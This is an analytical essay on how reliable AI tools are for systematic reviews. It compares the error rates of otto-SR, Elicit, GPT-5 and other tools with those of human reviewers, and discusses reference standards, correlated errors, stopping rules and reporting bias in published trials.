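Tahmasebi, Eisele-Metzger and Gartlehner (2026), in *Faster yet Reliable Systematic Reviews with AI*, write that around 15% of extracted data items contain errors. They cite Mathes, Klaßen and Pieper (2017), in *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality*, who reviewed six studies but did not calculate an overall rate. The 15% appears to come from one of the six, by Horton and colleagues (2010), which compared extractors with different amounts of experience and found that experienced extractors were no more accurate than beginners.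 The median share of inaccurate items ranged from 13.6% to 15.7% across the groups. Another 10% to 12% of items were missing, for a total of about 25%. A fair comparison with AI has to count omissions on both sides, especially since the model's most common mistake in Sercombe's evaluation was "not specified".

Xu and colleagues re-extracted the data from 201 reviews of adverse events and found at least one extraction error in 66.8% of the meta-analyses. The 85.1% mentioned earlier counts the same errors per review. *Evaluation of the replicability of systematic reviews with meta-analyses* (2026) reports that the rate per trial was much lower, at 17% (1,762 of 10,386). The rates differ because one faulty trial is enough to put an error in a meta-analysis. If 17% of trials have faulty data and the faults are independent, a meta-analysis of six trials has a 67% chance of containing at least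 one faulty trial.

Most of these errors change the pooled result little. *Evaluation of the replicability* repeated the first meta-analysis in each of ten reviews. Half of the results could not be fully replicated, but none was meaningfully different. By the same definitions, 42% of Xu's meta-analyses of binary outcomes were not fully replicable and fewer than 10% were meaningfully different. Older work that Mathes and colleagues summarise is less reassuring. Gøtzsche and colleagues checked two randomly chosen trials from each of 27 meta-analyses. In 63% of the meta-analyses, they found an error of more than 0.1 standard deviations for at least one of the two trials. They then recalculated the pooled results of ten meta-analyses with such errors, and seven were off by more than 0.1.

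### What otto-SR did

otto-SR uses language models to screen records, extract data and, in its later form, assess risk of bias. Its developers, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, compared it with human reviewers and released the results as a preprint in June 2025. A later version of the paper gives more detail on the design, including the size of each test:

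| Task | Material | otto-SR | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening, sensitivity | 32,357 records from 5 reviews | 96.7% | 81.7% |
| Screening, specificity | the same records | 97.9% | 98.1% |
| Extraction, accuracy | 4,495 data points from 495 studies in 7 reviews | 93.1% | 79.7% |

In screening, otto-SR missed about 3 in 100 relevant studies, while people missed 18, and it let through hardly any more irrelevant ones than they did. In extraction, it made about a third as many errors as people did, but that is still a lot for a whole review. The five-trial example from the first section needs ten numbers. If errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the ten is wrong is 51% at otto-SR's accuracy of 93.1% per number and 90% at the human accuracy of 79.7%.

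The later version adds a test of risk-of-bias judgements on 345 studies. Agreement with the reference standard (where 1 is perfect) was 0.98 for randomised trials, 0.95 for non-randomised studies rated with the Newcastle-Ottawa scale and 0.74 for studies of diagnostic tests.

Cao and colleagues then used otto-SR to redo and update all twelve reviews in one issue of the Cochrane Library, starting from 146,276 records. They reported in June 2025 that this took two days, compared with about 12 person-years by traditional methods. Otto-SR wrongly excluded a median of zero studies per review. It found 114 eligible studies, whereas the original reviews had 64. With the new data, two reviews gained a statistically significant result and one lost it.

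Statistical significance can change easily, so three changed results out of twelve do not necessarily mean that the original reviews were seriously flawed. Adding a sixth trial, with a log risk ratio of −0.20 and a standard error of 0.20, to the five in the first section's example would move the pooled risk ratio only from 0.84 (0.69 to 1.01) to 0.83 (0.70 to 0.99), but the result would become significant. This would happen whether the original authors had missed the trial, it had appeared after their search, or it should not be in the review at all.

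### What changed between the two versions

The June 2025 abstract concludes that language models can "autonomously conduct and update systematic reviews with superhuman performance". According to the later version, people checked otto-SR's screening and extraction in duplicate before the results went into the meta-analyses, and two people reviewed every discrepancy with the original Cochrane reviews. The later abstract omits the words "autonomously" and "superhuman", as well as the claim that the work took two days. The number of changed results is the same in both versions, so the checking may have been part of the study from the start. Cao's abstract for a health economics conference in May 2026 again describes the performance as superhuman and does not mention the human verification.

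The three changed results in the Cochrane exercise are more believable because two people checked otto-SR's outputs. But for the same reason, the results are weak evidence of what otto-SR would have published alone. To judge that, readers would need to know how many of its errors the checkers corrected.

The comparison with people in the first two tests has a different weakness, which is a low human baseline. The later version describes the human reviewers as graduate-level researchers, and the conference abstract calls their method a traditional dual human workflow. Their sensitivity was 81.7%, below that of a single participant in the Cochrane Crowd trial and far below the 97.5% for two. Part of the gap may be due to harder reviews. Losses at the full-text stage would also add to those at the abstract stage, and a pair that settles a disagreement can still exclude a study that one of them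 wanted to keep. Elicit, a company that sells its own review software, reports a sensitivity of 98% for two human reviewers at the full-text stage and 99.5% for its models. AI is ahead by 1.5 percentage points in Elicit's figures and by 15 in Cao's. Both sets of figures come from developers, and most of the difference between the two leads is due to the human baselines.

Outsiders have had little chance to repeat the test. As of 2026, the system had not been released publicly except as a preview for people who signed up early, according to *Otto-SR*, a UBC Wiki page for health librarians.

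### Newer models

otto-SR used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for screening and o3-mini-high for extraction, after Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had converted the PDFs to text, according to otto-SR's *Automating Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, an unsigned summary of the project. All three are old models by now. One would expect their successors to do better, but the tests so far do not show a clear gain over otto-SR's figures.

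*ProfOlaf* (2025), which describes a tool for literature reviews, had GPT-5.2 and a person screen the same 183 titles and 125 full texts, and scored both against the consensus of two other human raters. GPT-5.2 did about as well as the person overall. Its precision was slightly higher (a smaller share of the articles it kept were irrelevant), but its sensitivity was lower (it missed more relevant articles), which is the more serious error in a review. In extraction, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro got 5% to 7% of fields wrong in the knee surgery papers discussed in the previous section, about the same as otto-SR's 6.9%. In the brain imaging papers, four models of the same generation were each wrong on about 18% of items. The papers and questions chosen seem to affect the error rate at least as much as the model does, so a single error rate for AI is of little use.

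*Will generative AI help solve systematic literature reviews?* reports on a two-year research programme that set full-text screening to favour sensitivity. Sensitivity was at least 99%, but specificity was only 6% to 22%, so people still had to reject most of the irrelevant papers. In data extraction, the values the AI entered were almost always right (median accuracy 100%), but it left some out (completeness 85% to 98%). The AI omitted values more often from papers with many subgroups, dense data or non-significant findings.

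Much of the random error in a pooled result can cancel out, since some mistakes push the result up and others push it down. But if a system more often skips results that show no effect, the pooled result will make treatments look better than they are, and adding more trials will not help.

### A review that reached the opposite conclusion

A systematic review in the journal *Research Synthesis Methods* looks like a flat contradiction of otto-SR. It covered 19 studies that compared generative AI with people, and concluded that AI was not ready for use in evidence synthesis without human oversight. The error rates were often very high:

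| Task | Studies | AI error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Searching (relevant studies missed) | 3 | 68% to 96% |
| Screening titles and abstracts | 7 | 8% to 71%, median 34% |
| Screening full texts | 1 | 4% to 46% |
| Both screening stages together | 2 | 1% to 21% |
| Data extraction | 5 | 4% to 31% |
| Risk of bias | 3 | 10% to 56% |

Differences between the review and the otto-SR study explain much of the contradiction. The review's search ended in January 2025, so it covered models from 2023 and 2024. Some of the studies it included tested consumer chatbots such as Bing AI, whereas otto-SR was built for systematic reviews. The review also excluded preprints. Two of the differences are in method, and newer models will not remove them.

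The review's error rate for screening counts wrong exclusions and wrong inclusions together, so it can hide how many relevant studies were lost. If 2% of the records in the otto-SR test were relevant, otto-SR would have an error rate of 2.1% and the human reviewers 2.2%, although the humans wrongly excluded more than five times as many relevant studies. By contrast, a model with an error rate of 34% may have kept every relevant study and wrongly included about a third of the irrelevant records. Plain accuracy has a related problem. *PARIS* (2026) cites a pre-registered evaluation by Khraisha and colleagues in which GPT-4's accuracy matched that of humans on some tasks but fell once they adjusted for chance agreement and the small number of relevant records.

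Second, most of the 19 studies took a published human review as the correct answer. This makes the human error rate zero by definition, so AI can at best match it. These studies can estimate how often AI departs from a human review, but they cannot test whether it makes fewer errors than people. Many of them may also overstate the AI's performance, because the researchers often knew the right answers beforehand or adjusted the prompts during the evaluation to get the best results.

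### Who decides what is correct

Comparing the error rates of automated and human reviews requires a reference standard, a set of answers taken as correct. If ordinary human reviewers produced those answers, the standard contains their errors. Suppose a system gets 95% of items right, and the published review used as the standard gets 85% right. If their errors are independent and they never give the same wrong answer, they agree on 0.95 × 0.85 ≈ 81% of items. The system then scores 81%, and most of its apparent errors are the review's.

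Some differences between reviews are not errors. *A case study of binary outcome data extraction across three systematic reviews* (Carroll et al., 2013) distinguishes inaccurate numbers from differences of selection, where two reviews take different but defensible results from the same trial. In *Evaluation of the replicability*, reviewers' errors caused only 3 of 27 discrepancies in data extraction.

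For extraction and risk of bias, Cao and colleagues had blinded adjudicators check the original reviewers' answers before using them as the reference standard. This improves on most earlier studies because the system no longer loses points for correct answers where the review was wrong. It works fully only if the adjudicators reconsider every item. If they check only disputed items, an error that the system shares with the original review still counts as correct, and a person who extracts that item correctly is marked wrong. Lin and Yeh noted that the evaluation also used a language model as judge, which could hide further shared errors.

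The screening test used the original reviews' decisions after full-text screening as its reference standard, and the Cochrane exercise casts doubt on that test. If otto-SR was right that 114 studies were eligible, the original Cochrane authors had found only 56% of them. Some of the other 50 are probably newer trials, but in June 2025 Cao and colleagues estimated that the original authors had missed a median of two eligible studies per review. If the five reviews in the screening test were similarly incomplete, the sensitivities of 96.7% and 81.7% cover only the studies that earlier human reviewers had found. However, otto-SR may have read the eligibility criteria more loosely than the Cochrane authors intended, in which case some of the 50 were not missed. Dual human review of the discrepancies makes this less likely, but the people who wrote the criteria would be better placed to judge.

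Lizheng Shi, a professor at Tulane University, argues in AJMC's *Who Gets to Decide the Gold Standard in AI-Systematic Literature Reviews* (2026) that people already tolerate some error in human reviews, and that a transparent and well-documented process can reasonably serve as the gold standard. Documentation makes errors easier to trace. But a system can record every step and still take data from the wrong row of a table each time, so someone would still have to compare its answers with the papers.

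The scores could also be inflated if the models were trained on the original reviews. Those reviews were published before Cao and colleagues ran their tests, and published reviews usually list the studies they include. A model trained on these lists may have reproduced the reviewers' decisions without assessing the studies. This would raise otto-SR's sensitivity in the first test. It cannot easily explain the extra studies in the Cochrane exercise, because those studies were not on the original lists. Testing on unpublished reviews would show whether the scores hold without this advantage.

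### When a lower error rate is not enough

If otto-SR or a successor made half as many errors as people, reviews would contain fewer errors on average, which is a good reason to switch for someone who cares only about the total. But a single system may repeat the same mistake whenever it processes the same kind of table, while human mistakes vary from team to team.

If three human teams independently review the same trial, and each has a 10% chance of misreading its main result, all three will be wrong 0.1% of the time. If one system with a 5% error rate does all three reviews and reads the paper the same way each time, all three will be wrong 5% of the time. The error rate is half as high, but a reader who compares the reviews is fifty times as likely to find that all three misread the result.

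The same thing happens across different trials. If n reviews each face one similar decision, with error rate e and correlation r between the errors, then:

expected number of errors = n·e

standard deviation = √(n·e(1 − e)·(1 + (n − 1)·r))

If 100 independent human teams each do one review with an error rate of 10%, the expected number of wrong reviews is 10, with a standard deviation of 3. If one AI system does all 100 with an error rate of 5% and a correlation of 0.25 between errors, the expected number is 5, with a standard deviation of 11. The system usually makes fewer errors than the human teams, but occasionally it gets a large share of the 100 reviews wrong at once.

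Recurring errors are easier to correct than scattered human mistakes, provided somebody is still checking the reviews. Once somebody finds a recurring error, the developers can correct the system and rerun every affected review, whereas each human mistake has to be found separately.

Most of the direct evidence is about AI working with people. In Gartlehner's comparison on six ongoing reviews, for example, a person verified everything Claude extracted. The slightly lower error rate supports adding AI to a human process, but it does not show what the error rate would be without that person. Vivekanantha, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Using a large language model as a third reviewer*, kept both human screeners and added GPT-5 as a third, aiming to reduce errors rather than staff. Times Higher Education's *AI could speed up literature reviews from ‘weeks to hours’* (2026) reports on a paper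 by academics at Oxford and Imperial College London, who think AI could make reviews nearly 20 times faster but expect human oversight to remain necessary.

### CESAR

Cochrane is running CESAR, the study that comes closest to answering these questions. Gartlehner, Banda and colleagues published its protocol, *Cochrane evaluation of (semi-)automated review methods*, in August 2026. The study compares people alone, people with AI, and AI alone at screening abstracts, screening full texts and extracting data.

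The design comes from the adaptive platform trials that tested Covid-19 treatments. Several AI tools share one human comparison group, and the researchers can drop a tool that does badly or add a new one without starting again. This is useful because a conventional evaluation of AI tools may be out of date by the time it is published. The tests take place inside 10 to 15 real updates of Cochrane reviews. A model's training data may include the earlier version of a review, but not the decisions about the new records in an update, because those have not been published.

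Cochrane chose two tools, Laser AI and Nested Knowledge, from 48 submissions. otto-SR was one of the nine on the shortlist. Gartlehner, who leads CESAR, discloses in slides for a National Academies talk that the research institute RTI International invested in Nested Knowledge in 2024. Gartlehner reports no personal interest in either tool.

Besides measuring accuracy and time, the researchers will run each fully automated task ten times in one day to see how much the results vary. They will also grade errors by their consequences, counting an error as major if it could lead to wrong conclusions when left uncorrected, and track how errors affect the pooled results and certainty ratings. Gartlehner, in *What makes Cochrane’s new AI study innovative?*, calls this the first attempt to quantify how AI errors affect a review's findings.

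There is no agreed level at which an AI tool is good enough, so the team took most of its limits from a survey of what users expect. In screening, the team excludes a tool if its sensitivity is below 80% or the upper end of its 95% confidence interval is below 95%. For extraction, the corresponding limits are 90% and 98%, with a separate limit of about 3% on major errors. These rules are lenient because there are few reviews. A tool that kept 18 of 20 relevant studies would have an interval from roughly 70% to 97% and would stay in the study, although it missed one in ten. The planned statistics are exploratory and descriptive, so CESAR may be better at identifying a bad tool than at proving that a good one matches two careful people.

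Cochrane planned interim analyses for mid-2026 and results for late 2026. No results had appeared by early December.

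## Relevant studies lost in searching and screening

Readers of a finished review often cannot tell that a relevant study was wrongly excluded or never found. Reviewers usually list the papers they rejected after reading the full text, with a reason for each, so a reader can challenge those decisions. For records rejected on title and abstract, they report only a total, which does not include studies the search missed. The pooled result does not reveal the missing studies either, because the remaining trials still produce a plausible estimate with a confidence interval.

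The harm from a missing study depends on which study it is, though the review would look complete either way. In the five-trial example from the first section, trial E was the only one with a higher risk of death in the treated group. Without it, the pooled risk ratio falls from 0.84 (0.69 to 1.01) to 0.78 (0.63 to 0.97), and the drug appears to work. If trial D, which had the most favorable result, is missing instead, the risk ratio is 0.87 (0.71 to 1.07).

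### Ten thousand records

Suppose a search returns 10,000 records, of which 50 are relevant, and the screener has otto-SR's sensitivity of 96.7% and specificity of 97.9%:

| | Kept | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 48 | 2 | 50 |
| Irrelevant | 209 | 9,741 | 9,950 |
| Total | 257 | 9,743 | 10,000 |

The screener saves a great deal of work, since people read 257 papers in full without first going through 10,000 abstracts. The 2 lost studies are among the 9,743 rejected records, and a random sample of a few hundred of these will usually contain neither. If the screener's errors are independent, the chance that it keeps all 50 relevant studies is 0.967⁵⁰, or about 19%.

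### Search strings with invented or missing terms

A sensitivity of 96.7% is measured only on the studies that the search found. In a conventional search, the searcher joins synonyms for one concept with OR and different concepts with AND. The search string contains ordinary words and also subject headings, the standard labels that a database attaches to its papers.

Language models can draft search strings, but they sometimes invent a subject heading. If the invented heading is the only term for its concept, the search returns nothing and somebody notices. If it is one of several synonyms, the search still returns thousands of results but misses the papers that only the correct heading would have found. Leaving out a synonym has the same effect.

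Wills (2026), who designs searches for a living, notes in *Comprehensive Systematic and Scoping Review Searches and AI Tools* that headings differ between databases, so a person has to confirm every heading the model suggests in each database and look for any it left out. Wills expects this to take about as long as translating the search by hand. Human searchers also misspell terms or overlook variants, which is why information specialists have a standard procedure for reviewing each other's searches. Wills thinks AI could be useful as an extra check on a finished search.

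A 2026 scoping review, *Automation of Living Clinical Practice Guideline Development*, found that language models can write search syntax but are not yet reliable enough to search or screen on their own. A search with correct syntax will run but can still miss relevant studies.

### AI search tools compared with conventional searches

Other tools take a question in plain language and return a list of papers. *Artificial Intelligence and the Literature Search* (Adam, 2026) presents results from a regularly updated review for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, last searched in October 2025. Across 18 studies of 22 search tools, median recall was 17%, with a range from 0% to 97%. Tools for the narrower task of recognising a study's design, such as whether it is a randomised trial, had a median recall of 98%. Because the range for search tools is so wide, their median is a poor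 guide to any one product, and a tool's recall needs testing before anyone relies on it.

Lau and Golder (2025) tested the paid version of Elicit in *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses*. In February and March 2025, they entered the questions from four completed reviews and adjusted Elicit's screening criteria to match those of the original reviews.

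| Review | Relevant studies | Found by Elicit | Found by the original search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms of vaping | 58 | 27.6% | 96.6% |
| Physical activity programmes | 51 | 25.5% | 98.0% |
| Drugs in fertility treatment | 52 | 69.2% | 92.3% |
| Breast reconstruction | 45 | 35.6% | 91.1% |

On average, Elicit found 39.5% of the relevant studies and the original searches found 94.5%. Golder had worked on two of the four reviews, and the original searches' figures are somewhat too high because a study that both methods missed lowers neither method's figure. Even so, the gap is too large for these problems to explain. If the search in the 10,000-record example also found 94.5% of relevant studies, about 3 more never reached the screener, so about 5 of 53 were lost in total.

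Elicit missed 125 of the studies in the original reviews. It found 34 of these but rejected them, and it never retrieved the other 91. Of those 91, 76 were in Semantic Scholar, the database that Elicit searches, so gaps in coverage explain only a small part of the loss. A likelier cause is that Elicit screens only the 500 papers it ranks as most relevant, so it never checks lower-ranked papers against the inclusion criteria.

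Elicit's screening was also inconsistent. It gave two copies of the same paper scores of 4.1 and 4.8, then kept one and rejected the other. It also rejected an eligible breast reconstruction study that it had scored 4.8, but accepted other studies with the same score.

An excerpt from *Evaluation of AI Tools Versus the PRISMA Method for Literature Search* reports that Elicit found 15 of the 30 studies included in one glaucoma review, 2 of 32 in a second, 6 of 14 in a third and 3 of 30 in a fourth. Elicit has changed since these tests, and newer versions may do better.

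Results can also vary from run to run. OwnYourAI, a vendor's website, summarises a test in which three Elicit searches returned 246, 169 and 172 articles. Ettien, Downing and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches*, had librarians enter identical prompts into six chat tools, most of which gave different people largely different citations. Those tests took place in August and September 2024, so the models are long out of date, but the problem remains for any tool that hides its search. Others can inspect and rerun a conventional search string, whereas someone who runs an AI search once cannot tell what a second run would have added.

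A more recent paper, *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools* (Di Febo, Jeanneret Medina and colleagues, 2026), tested ChatGPT with GPT-5 and web search against four systematic reviews of cardiac resynchronisation, a pacemaker treatment for heart failure. The researchers asked ChatGPT for as many clinical studies as each review contained, 59 in total. It named 25 of the reviews' studies and missed 34. Heart specialists who did not know where each reference came from rated 18 of the missed studies as relevant and 7 as key references. Ten of ChatGPT's references were fabricated, all in long lists on emerging topics. The test was somewhat unfair to ChatGPT because the number of references was fixed, so every good study it named from outside a review took the place of one from inside it.

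ChatGPT found 12 relevant studies that the reviews did not include, and Elicit found 11 that Lau and Golder's original searches had missed. Four of these were fertility trials that neither MEDLINE nor Embase, the two main medical databases, had indexed. *Searching smarter, not harder* gives another reason why AI tools can find studies that conventional searches miss. They can match papers by meaning, while a keyword search works only if the searcher and the paper's authors use the same vocabulary. Adding an AI tool to a conventional search should therefore reduce the number of lost studies, but replacing the conventional search with one will probably increase it.

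### Ranking tools: GPT-5 and ASReview

Ranking tools put the most promising records at the top of the list and leave the decisions to a person. A relevant study is lost only if that person stops reading before reaching it. Sung, Altahsh and Garrison (2026), in *AI-Assisted Systematic Review*, tested how far down the list relevant studies can fall. They repeated the database searches of 25 recent Cochrane reviews, which gave 144,120 abstracts, and had GPT-5 rank them. The prompt contained the review's PICO criteria and one example of an included study. The abstracts included 535 main reports of included studies and 588 supplementary ones, such as protocols and subgroup analyses.

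GPT-5 ranked 79.4% of the main reports and 65.1% of the supplementary ones in the top 15% of abstracts. But it ranked some so low that reviewers would have had to read 89% of the abstracts to find every main report, and 96% to find every supplementary one. Sung and colleagues could not explain why those reports ranked so low.

They also tested ASReview on the ten most recent of these reviews, starting with three included studies and labelling up to 500 records per review. This found 373 of the 419 included publications (89%) after reading no more than 5,000 of 80,298 abstracts. Because the researchers stopped at 500 records, nobody knows whether the 46 missing publications would have turned up soon afterwards.

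Sung and colleagues conclude that people still need to read every abstract. However, people who read every abstract also miss studies. In the Cochrane Crowd trial, single screeners missed about 13% and pairs about 3%. An 11% loss from a ranking tool therefore looks similar to that of a single inexperienced screener, but the losses add up when such a screener uses the tool. The more serious problem is that reviewers using the tool cannot tell whether their review is one of the bad cases.

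### When to stop reading

A stopping rule determines when the reviewer stops screening a ranked list. Every record below that point counts as excluded, although nobody has read it. The common rules rest on different assumptions.

With a **fixed cut-off**, the reviewer reads only the first 500 records, or the first 15%. This assumes that the ranking puts every relevant record above the cut-off, which neither tool did in Sung's test. A fixed number also covers a different share of the records in each review. The searches in that test returned between 152 and 39,132 records, so the first 500 would cover all of the smallest review and 1.3% of the largest.

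**A run of irrelevant records.** The reviewer stops after, say, 100 irrelevant records in a row. This assumes that if relevant records were left, the program would have placed at least one of them near the top of the unread list. It fails when the remaining studies look unlike those already found, because the program then has no idea where to put them and their order is close to random. If m relevant records are scattered at random among N unread ones, then:

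chance that the next k records are all irrelevant ≈ (1 − k/N)ᵐ

If 10 of 9,000 unread records are relevant, the next 100 have an 89% chance of all being irrelevant, so the reviewer would very likely stop without reading any of the ten. The run of irrelevant records would have to be about 2,330 long to bring that chance down to 5%.

The reviewer can base the stopping point on **an estimated total** of relevant records. They first read a random sample to estimate the total, then stop after finding 95% of that number. This requires an accurate estimate, which is difficult to get when relevant records are rare. In the 10,000-record example, a random sample of 500 would contain two or three relevant records. If it contains two, the estimate is 40, with a 95% interval from about 5 to 144. The reviewer would then stop after finding 38 of the actual 50, a sensitivity of 76%.

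In a **statistical test**, the reviewer works through the top of the list, then reads the remaining records in random order until a sensitivity below 95% becomes implausible. This makes no assumption about the ranking, but it can require a lot of reading. Suppose the reviewer has found 48 relevant records and 8,000 are unread. Sensitivity is below 95% if three or more relevant records remain. By the formula above, the reviewer has to read about 5,050 of the 8,000 without finding a relevant one before the chance of missing all three falls to 5%. For a review with few relevant studies, the test can take up most of the time the ranking saved.

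A reviewer may stop screening once the program has found a set of studies already known to be relevant, for instance from an older review. This assumes that the unknown relevant studies are as easy to find as the known ones, but they are probably harder to find, since earlier reviewers missed them or they are new.

All of these rules also assume that the reviewer labels records correctly. If a reviewer wrongly labels a relevant record as irrelevant, a program that learns from the labels also moves similar records down the list. The acceptable risk depends on the type of review. Swab, in the Journal of the Medical Library Association, cites guidance that automatic exclusion may be acceptable in rapid reviews, which give up some completeness for speed.

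### Screeners that answer yes or no

A language model that answers "include" or "exclude" for every record needs no stopping rule, but the wording of its prompt similarly affects how many relevant records are lost. In *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles*, Sanghera, Thirunavukarasu and colleagues (2024) compared prompts that favoured inclusion to different degrees. Prompts that favoured it more strongly made the models keep more relevant records, but also more irrelevant ones.

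The researchers used all 23 reviews from one issue of the Cochrane Library. They first tried six models on 800 records, then ran five of them, each with its chosen prompt, on nearly 120,000. In the larger test, the models' sensitivity ranged from 75.6% to 100%, and their precision from 0.4% to 9.6%. At 0.4% precision, one in 250 kept records is relevant, compared with about one in 440 before screening, so such a model saves little work. Performance varied considerably between reviews, so a model that does well on average may still lose many studies in a particular review. Reviewers will not notice this unless they test the model on that topic first.

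These models are from 2023 and 2024, and current ones should combine high sensitivity with better precision, as otto-SR already did. Sanghera and colleagues' results for pairs of screeners are less likely to go out of date. When one "include" was enough to keep a record, 66 pairs kept every relevant record in the 800-record test. When both screeners had to say "include", the pairs kept fewer irrelevant records but tended to lose more relevant ones.

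This follows from the formula for correlated errors. Suppose each screener misses 3.3% of relevant studies, as otto-SR did, and the correlation between their errors is 0.5. Under the first rule, a study is lost only if both screeners miss it, so 1.7% of relevant studies are lost. Under the second rule, a study is lost if either screener misses it, so 4.9% are lost. If the errors were independent, the losses would be 0.1% and 6.5%, respectively. Using two different models therefore reduces losses under the first rule but increases them under the second.

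### Two different models or two copies of one

In *MetaRigor*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of models directly. MetaRigor is an end-to-end system that normally screens with two different models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna. At the title and abstract stage, a record advances only if both models mark it "include". At the full-text stage, a third model settles disagreements. The researchers also ran the system with two copies of Luna and with two copies of DeepSeek, on 822 abstracts and 300 full texts from five reviews. The counts below are calculated from the percentages they report. A study family is a trial and all its reports.

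| Screening models | Abstracts kept (relevant) | Full texts kept (relevant) | Study families recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek and Luna | 46 (24 of 25) | 38 (24 of 25) | 22 of 25 |
| Luna twice | 52 (24 of 25) | 37 (22 of 25) | 21 of 25 |
| DeepSeek twice | 193 (25 of 25) | 50 (22 of 25) | 21 of 25 |

The mixed pair did best, but by only one study family, which could easily be chance. At the abstract stage, it kept fewer irrelevant records, as one would expect when two different models both have to agree, but only the pair of DeepSeek copies lost no relevant studies. The mixed pair's advantage in relevant studies appeared at the full-text stage, where a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Terra, settled its disagreements. In the other two set-ups, Luna and DeepSeek each settled their own disagreements, so the better result may be due to Terra rather than to mixing models. Using different models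 still makes sense in theory, but 25 studies are too few to show how much it helps.

### Companion reports that nobody links to the trial

A review can include a trial but miss some of its results. For example, a trial's main paper may cover the first year, and a later paper may report deaths after five years. If the screener rejects the later paper, or the software fails to link it to the trial, the review still lists the trial as included but omits it from the five-year analysis. Readers will probably assume that the trial did not follow its patients for that long.

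The opposite mistake is to treat the later paper as a separate trial, which counts the same patients twice. Entering trial A twice in the five-trial example changes the pooled risk ratio to 0.82 (0.69 to 0.97), which is statistically significant even though the analysis includes no new patients.

Companion reports seem to be easier to lose than main papers, at least for some tools. In Sung's test, GPT-5 placed far fewer companion reports than main papers in its top 15%, although ASReview found 89% of both. MetaRigor collects all reports of a trial in one packet and marks those it cannot assign as unresolved, so a person can see something is missing. It recovered 27 of 29 companion reports with the mixed pair, 25 with two copies of DeepSeek and 23 with two copies of Luna. In the same test, meta-pipe recovered 24 companion reports but only 12 of the 25 study families. Xie and colleagues ran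 meta-pipe on DeepSeek instead of the Claude models it was built for, so it might normally do better.

### Whether the lost studies are a random sample

Losing studies at random only makes the pooled estimate less precise, but losing mostly studies with a certain kind of result biases it.

The losses are probably not random. A paper with unusual wording matches fewer search terms and looks less like the examples a ranking tool has learned from. A record without an abstract gives the screener only a title to judge. A paper in another language may use none of the expected terms. The two Cochrane tests left out many of these records. Sanghera and colleagues removed 8,604 records without abstracts, nearly 7% of the total, and Sung and colleagues used only abstracts in English. Their figures therefore don't measure how often AI loses such records, and the true losses in a full review could be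 higher.

Lau and Golder's results suggest that vague reporting contributes to missed studies. Elicit rejected several eligible studies because the participants' exact ages, the country or the year of publication were unclear. It also did much better on the fertility drugs than on the two public health topics, where populations and interventions are harder to define. In Sanghera's test, human screeners also tended to have difficulty with the reviews on which the models had low sensitivity, though the relationship was weak (R² = 0.20). A human second screener may therefore miss some of the same studies as the model.

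AI search tools may also favor highly cited papers. The articles that ChatGPT found for Di Febo and colleagues had a median of 130 citations, compared with 31 for those from PubMed, a free database of medical papers. This is weak evidence about what a full review would lose, because the comparison used only the top ten results of each search and one of the PubMed queries was limited to leading journals. But if trials with favorable results attract more citations, a tool that favors highly cited papers will make treatments look better than they are. Lau and Golder suggest further research on whether Elicit is biased in the types of studies it includes.

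## Trials and outcomes that were never published

Even a review with perfect searching and screening can end up with a biased set of results, because researchers do not publish everything they find. Reporting bias arises when the decision to publish a result depends on what the result shows. Sometimes a whole trial stays unpublished. In other cases, the published article leaves out an outcome or replaces the planned main outcome with a more favorable one.

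A better search or a second screener can recover a study that the first screener missed, but not a trial that was never published. Missing an unpublished trial also doesn't lower a system's measured sensitivity, because the reference standard usually doesn't contain the trial either.

Without trial E, the five-trial example shows a benefit, with a pooled risk ratio of 0.78 (0.63 to 0.97). If the company behind that trial never publishes it, even a faultless review of the published literature will produce this result. If the company publishes trial E but reports only hospital admissions, the result for deaths is again 0.78. Readers can see that the review lists five trials and pools only four for deaths, but they may assume that trial E did not count deaths.

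### Antidepressants, reboxetine and oseltamivir

Measuring reporting bias requires a list of trials compiled before their results were known. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has such a list. Companies must register every trial they intend to use to support an application, and must later report the results using the methods they planned. Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, obtained the FDA's reviews of 12 antidepressants approved between 1987 and 2004. They looked for a journal article on each of the 74 trials, and asked the manufacturers before counting a trial as unpublished.

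| FDA's judgement of the trial | Published in agreement with the FDA | Published as positive against the FDA's judgement | Not published | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 37 | – | 1 | 38 |
| Questionable | 0 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Negative | 3 | 5 | 16 | 24 |
| Total | 40 | 11 | 23 | 74 |

In the journals, 48 of 51 trials appeared positive (94%), whereas the FDA judged 38 of 74 to be positive (51%). In the 11 trials that the journals presented as positive against the FDA's judgement, the planned primary outcome had not reached significance. Nine of the articles omitted that outcome, and two gave more prominence to a better result.

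Turner and colleagues also pooled the effect sizes as Hedges' g. The pooled effect was 0.31 for all 74 trials. For the published trials alone, it was 0.37 using the FDA's numbers and 0.41 using the journals'. Roughly 0.06 of the inflation therefore came from missing trials and 0.04 from how the articles reported the others. An automated system that found every article and copied every number correctly would get 0.41, about a third too high. The drugs beat placebo on average, so the bias exaggerated a real effect. Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies and authors had held back the unpublished trials or journals had rejected them.

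Unpublished data changed the conclusion about reboxetine, another antidepressant. In 2010, researchers at IQWiG, the German institute that assesses treatments for the public health system, published an analysis of 13 trials in the BMJ. Data on 74% of the 4,098 patients had never been published before. The published data overstated the drug's advantage over placebo by up to 115%. With all the data included, reboxetine was not significantly better than placebo at producing remission, and it did worse than the most common type of antidepressant.

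The dispute over oseltamivir (Tamiflu), a flu drug that many governments stockpiled, changed how some reviewers work. A 2003 analysis of ten company-funded trials had reported fewer complications and hospital admissions, but most of those trials had never been published in full. When Cochrane reviewers could not verify the analysis in 2009, they stopped relying on journal articles and asked for the clinical study reports, the detailed accounts that companies write for regulators. These often run to thousands of pages and include the protocol, the analysis plan and full tables of results. The reviewers' 2014 report found that oseltamivir shortened symptoms in adults by about 17 hours but found no significant effect on hospital admissions. A later analysis of individual patients' data in the Lancet did find fewer admissions among people with confirmed influenza, so the dispute continued, though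 the clinical study reports allowed both sides to argue about the same trials.

### Switched outcomes in leading journals

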